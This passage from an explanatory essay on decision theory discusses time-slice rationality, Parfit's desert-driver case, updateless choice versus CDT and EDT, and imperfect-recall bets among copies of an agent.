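A more radical reply denies that one agent has made both bets. According to the philosopher Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality (2015), what is rational for an agent at a given time depends only on its situation at that time. DiGiovanni uses this idea to argue against updateless choice and the demand that agents be dynamically consistent. On this view, a person today and the same person tomorrow are two decision-makers who usually share values but have different evidence. Today's self may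 limit what tomorrow's self can do, or turn down an offer because tomorrow's self would respond to it badly. But tomorrow's self has no duty to complete a sequence of choices that looked good today, because it chooses only its own action.

The disagreement is clearest in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if the traveller will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so EDT and CDT both advise against it, and the driver leaves followers of either theory to die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to paying, it must also be rational to pay without the commitment. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that the traveller would be glad to set up a bomb that would blow off an arm unless the driver got the money, and so might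 as well pay without the bomb.

DiGiovanni compares the traveller's later self to the traveller's mother, who wants her child to live just as much. If she met the traveller and the driver in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demanded that she burn $5, she would have no reason to do it. DiGiovanni accepts that convincing oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational may help. But people also use the updateless argument where no earlier self existed to make a commitment, and they may mistake an intention for a binding commitment. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay asked whether there could be a "time-slice FDT" that would take one box in Newcomb's problem but refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

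The copies with theorems do have earlier selves, who accepted the first bet before finding any proofs. A defender of time-slice rationality can still say that each self took the better option given its own evidence, and that neither chose the two bets together. This answers the charge that a certain loss must be irrational. But the second offer loses money on average even without the first bet. If 1,000 pairs of copies worked on different theorems, half of them true, and each pair considered only its own winnings, the pairs would lose about $250 in total by accepting the second offer.

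*Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that AI systems and teams should judge each choice by its effect on the payoff expected before the game begins, though it grants that human agents may care about how a choice affects their current selves. If an agent has a 1% chance of reaching a situation where it could gain $1, taking the dollar is worth $1 judged from within the situation and $0.01 judged from the start. Taking it is the better choice from both perspectives, but for a copy considering the second offer, the better choice depends on the perspective.

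Time-slice rationality is a weaker defence of the CDT agent that buys Demski's certificate for $2 and sells it for $1. DiGiovanni's defence relies on the later self having evidence that the earlier self lacked. The CDT agent makes both trades just before its choice and observes nothing in between, so its later self has no new evidence to justify the sale.
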